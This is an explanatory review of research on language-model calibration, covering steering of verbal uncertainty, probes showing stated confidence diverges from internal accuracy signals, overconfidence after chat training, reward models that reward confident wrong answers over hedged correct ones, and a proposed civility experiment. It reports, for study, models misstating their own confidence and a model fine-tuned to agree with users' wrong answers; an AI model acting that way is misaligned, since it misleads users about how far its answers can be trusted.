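Models appear to have a direction in their activations for how much doubt they express. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models answer trivia questions and used another model to score how uncertain each answer sounded. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations for the questions with the most certain answers from the average for those with the most uncertain ones. Steering along this direction made the models express more or less doubt.

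To estimate a model's actual uncertainty, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the meanings varied. They then steered the models whenever a detector predicted a hallucination, and steered more strongly when an answer sounded much more certain than the estimate justified. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

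| Model | Correlation of expressed and actual uncertainty, before / after | Confident wrong answers, before / after | Refusals, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 / 0.55 | 32.4% / 22.3% | 19.1% / 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 / 0.60 | 46.9% / 29.1% | 7.8% / 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 / 0.39 | 48.1% / 34.6% | 16.2% / 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 / 0.76 | 29.7% / 23.5% | 6.1% / 10.1% |

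The steering cut confident wrong answers by about 30% on average, while the share of correct answers fell by only 1 to 2 points. About half of the reduction came from the models hedging wrong answers, and most of the rest came from refusals. Steering in random directions also helped, producing between a third and three quarters of the reduction in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the questions. Part of the benefit therefore came from disturbing the model whenever the detector triggered.

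The correlations before steering probably understate how well the models expressed their uncertainty. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses great doubt, but its replies all have the same meaning, so it scores as certain on the measure of actual uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was 0.05 on the set where it refused 43% of the questions.

Ji and colleagues did not compare their direction with one for politeness. Any overlap between the two directions would be hard to interpret, because their two groups contained different questions, so their direction may include topic or difficulty as well as doubt.

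In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared high and low stated confidence on the same question, so that differences between questions would not skew the results. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 rather than with a hedge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes for how often the model would be right and for its stated confidence had a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. The model therefore held information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence largely did not reflect.

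Steering the stated confidence toward a target set by the accuracy probe for each question reduced calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. If civility training distorted only a model's stated confidence, similar steering might correct it.

### Calibration after chat training

Early studies, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, found that models were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after the training that turned them into chatbots. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each pair was a base model, which had only been pretrained, and its chat version. The calibration errors below are averages over the six pairs, calculated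 from the study's results on MMLU.

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Chat models, plain prompt | Chat models, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The chat models in chat format answered more questions correctly than the base models (73% versus 68%), but their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. The test makes stated confidence look especially bad because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, only one of which was right. A model that claimed 85% confidence in every option would have an error of 0.60.

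These results don't show that civility caused the miscalibration, because chat training changes far more than tone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after the whole training process and did not vary how polite the training replies were.

One of their experiments is evidence against courtesy as an explanation for overconfidence. They showed each chat model the same answer either as its own reply or as a suggestion from the user. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it was their own, depending on the measure. If their overconfidence came from politely deferring to the user, they should have been more confident in the user's suggestion.

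### Do raters reward hedging?

Preference training could push a model away from polite hedging. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that a hedged tone lowers readers' trust, while a confident one raises it even for wrong answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias in the training data for a reward model, which scores replies during preference training. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose.

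The reward model had a much stronger bias. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic openings such as "I'm 100% certain it's" and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I think it's". Readers treat plain statements as confident. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

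The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with this hedge, which rewards misplaced confidence.

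Fein and colleagues then found a direction for hedging in each reward model and removed it. This reduced the penalty for hedging, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. So the bias against hedging was fairly easy to separate from the models' judgement of quality.

People seem to like softer wording when the subject is their own behaviour. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took replies telling people that they had been in the wrong and had language models rewrite them to sound more receptive. The rewrites kept the verdict but acknowledged the other person's perspective and hedged more. The 200 participants rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and those of chatbot replies 0.13 points higher. The rewrites also changed other things, so it is unclear how much the hedges contributed.

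A model trained on both kinds of preference might learn to hedge when it disagrees with someone and to state facts without hedging. Its "I think" would then signal disagreement more than doubt, and readers would misjudge its confidence in both situations. No experiment here tests this.

### What would test the link?

The closest training experiment, Sahoo's *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), rewarded agreement rather than politeness. It trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Despite the title, calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103 on 1,000 MMLU questions, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The training also rewarded confident wording, but Sahoo measured only the model's probabilities, so the experiment could have missed a change in how confident the model sounded.

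*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) used prompts to give models different personalities, including a disagreeable one, and measured their over- and underconfidence when they judged the relevance of search results. The effects varied with the size and design of the model. However, agreeableness is broader than civility, and a prompt that describes a personality may change more than tone.

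Studies that did vary warmth or politeness, such as those by Ibrahim and colleagues and Cai and colleagues, measured accuracy but not calibration. The accuracy losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found could alone worsen calibration. If an overconfident model became 7 points less accurate and its confidence stayed the same, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would grow by 7 points.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same factual answers in different styles:

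| Training replies | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Two of the eight cables are corroded." |
| Polite, no hedge | "Thank you for asking. Two of the eight cables are corroded." |
| Polite, with a hedge | "Thank you for asking. I think two of the eight cables are corroded." |
| Rude, no hedge | "Two of the eight cables are corroded, you idiot." |
| Rude, with a hedge | "I think two of the eight cables are corroded, you idiot." |

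The researcher would ask every copy the same new questions, some with a wrong suggestion from the user. For each answer, they would record the probability the model assigns to it, the percentage the model states when asked, and how likely readers think the answer is to be correct from its wording alone. They would need both calibration error and the Brier score, because a model that hedges every answer can have low calibration error without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

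If calibration changed only in the copies trained with hedges, shared wording would explain its link to civility. If training with thanks alone made a model more overconfident than training with plain replies did, shared wording could not fully explain the link.
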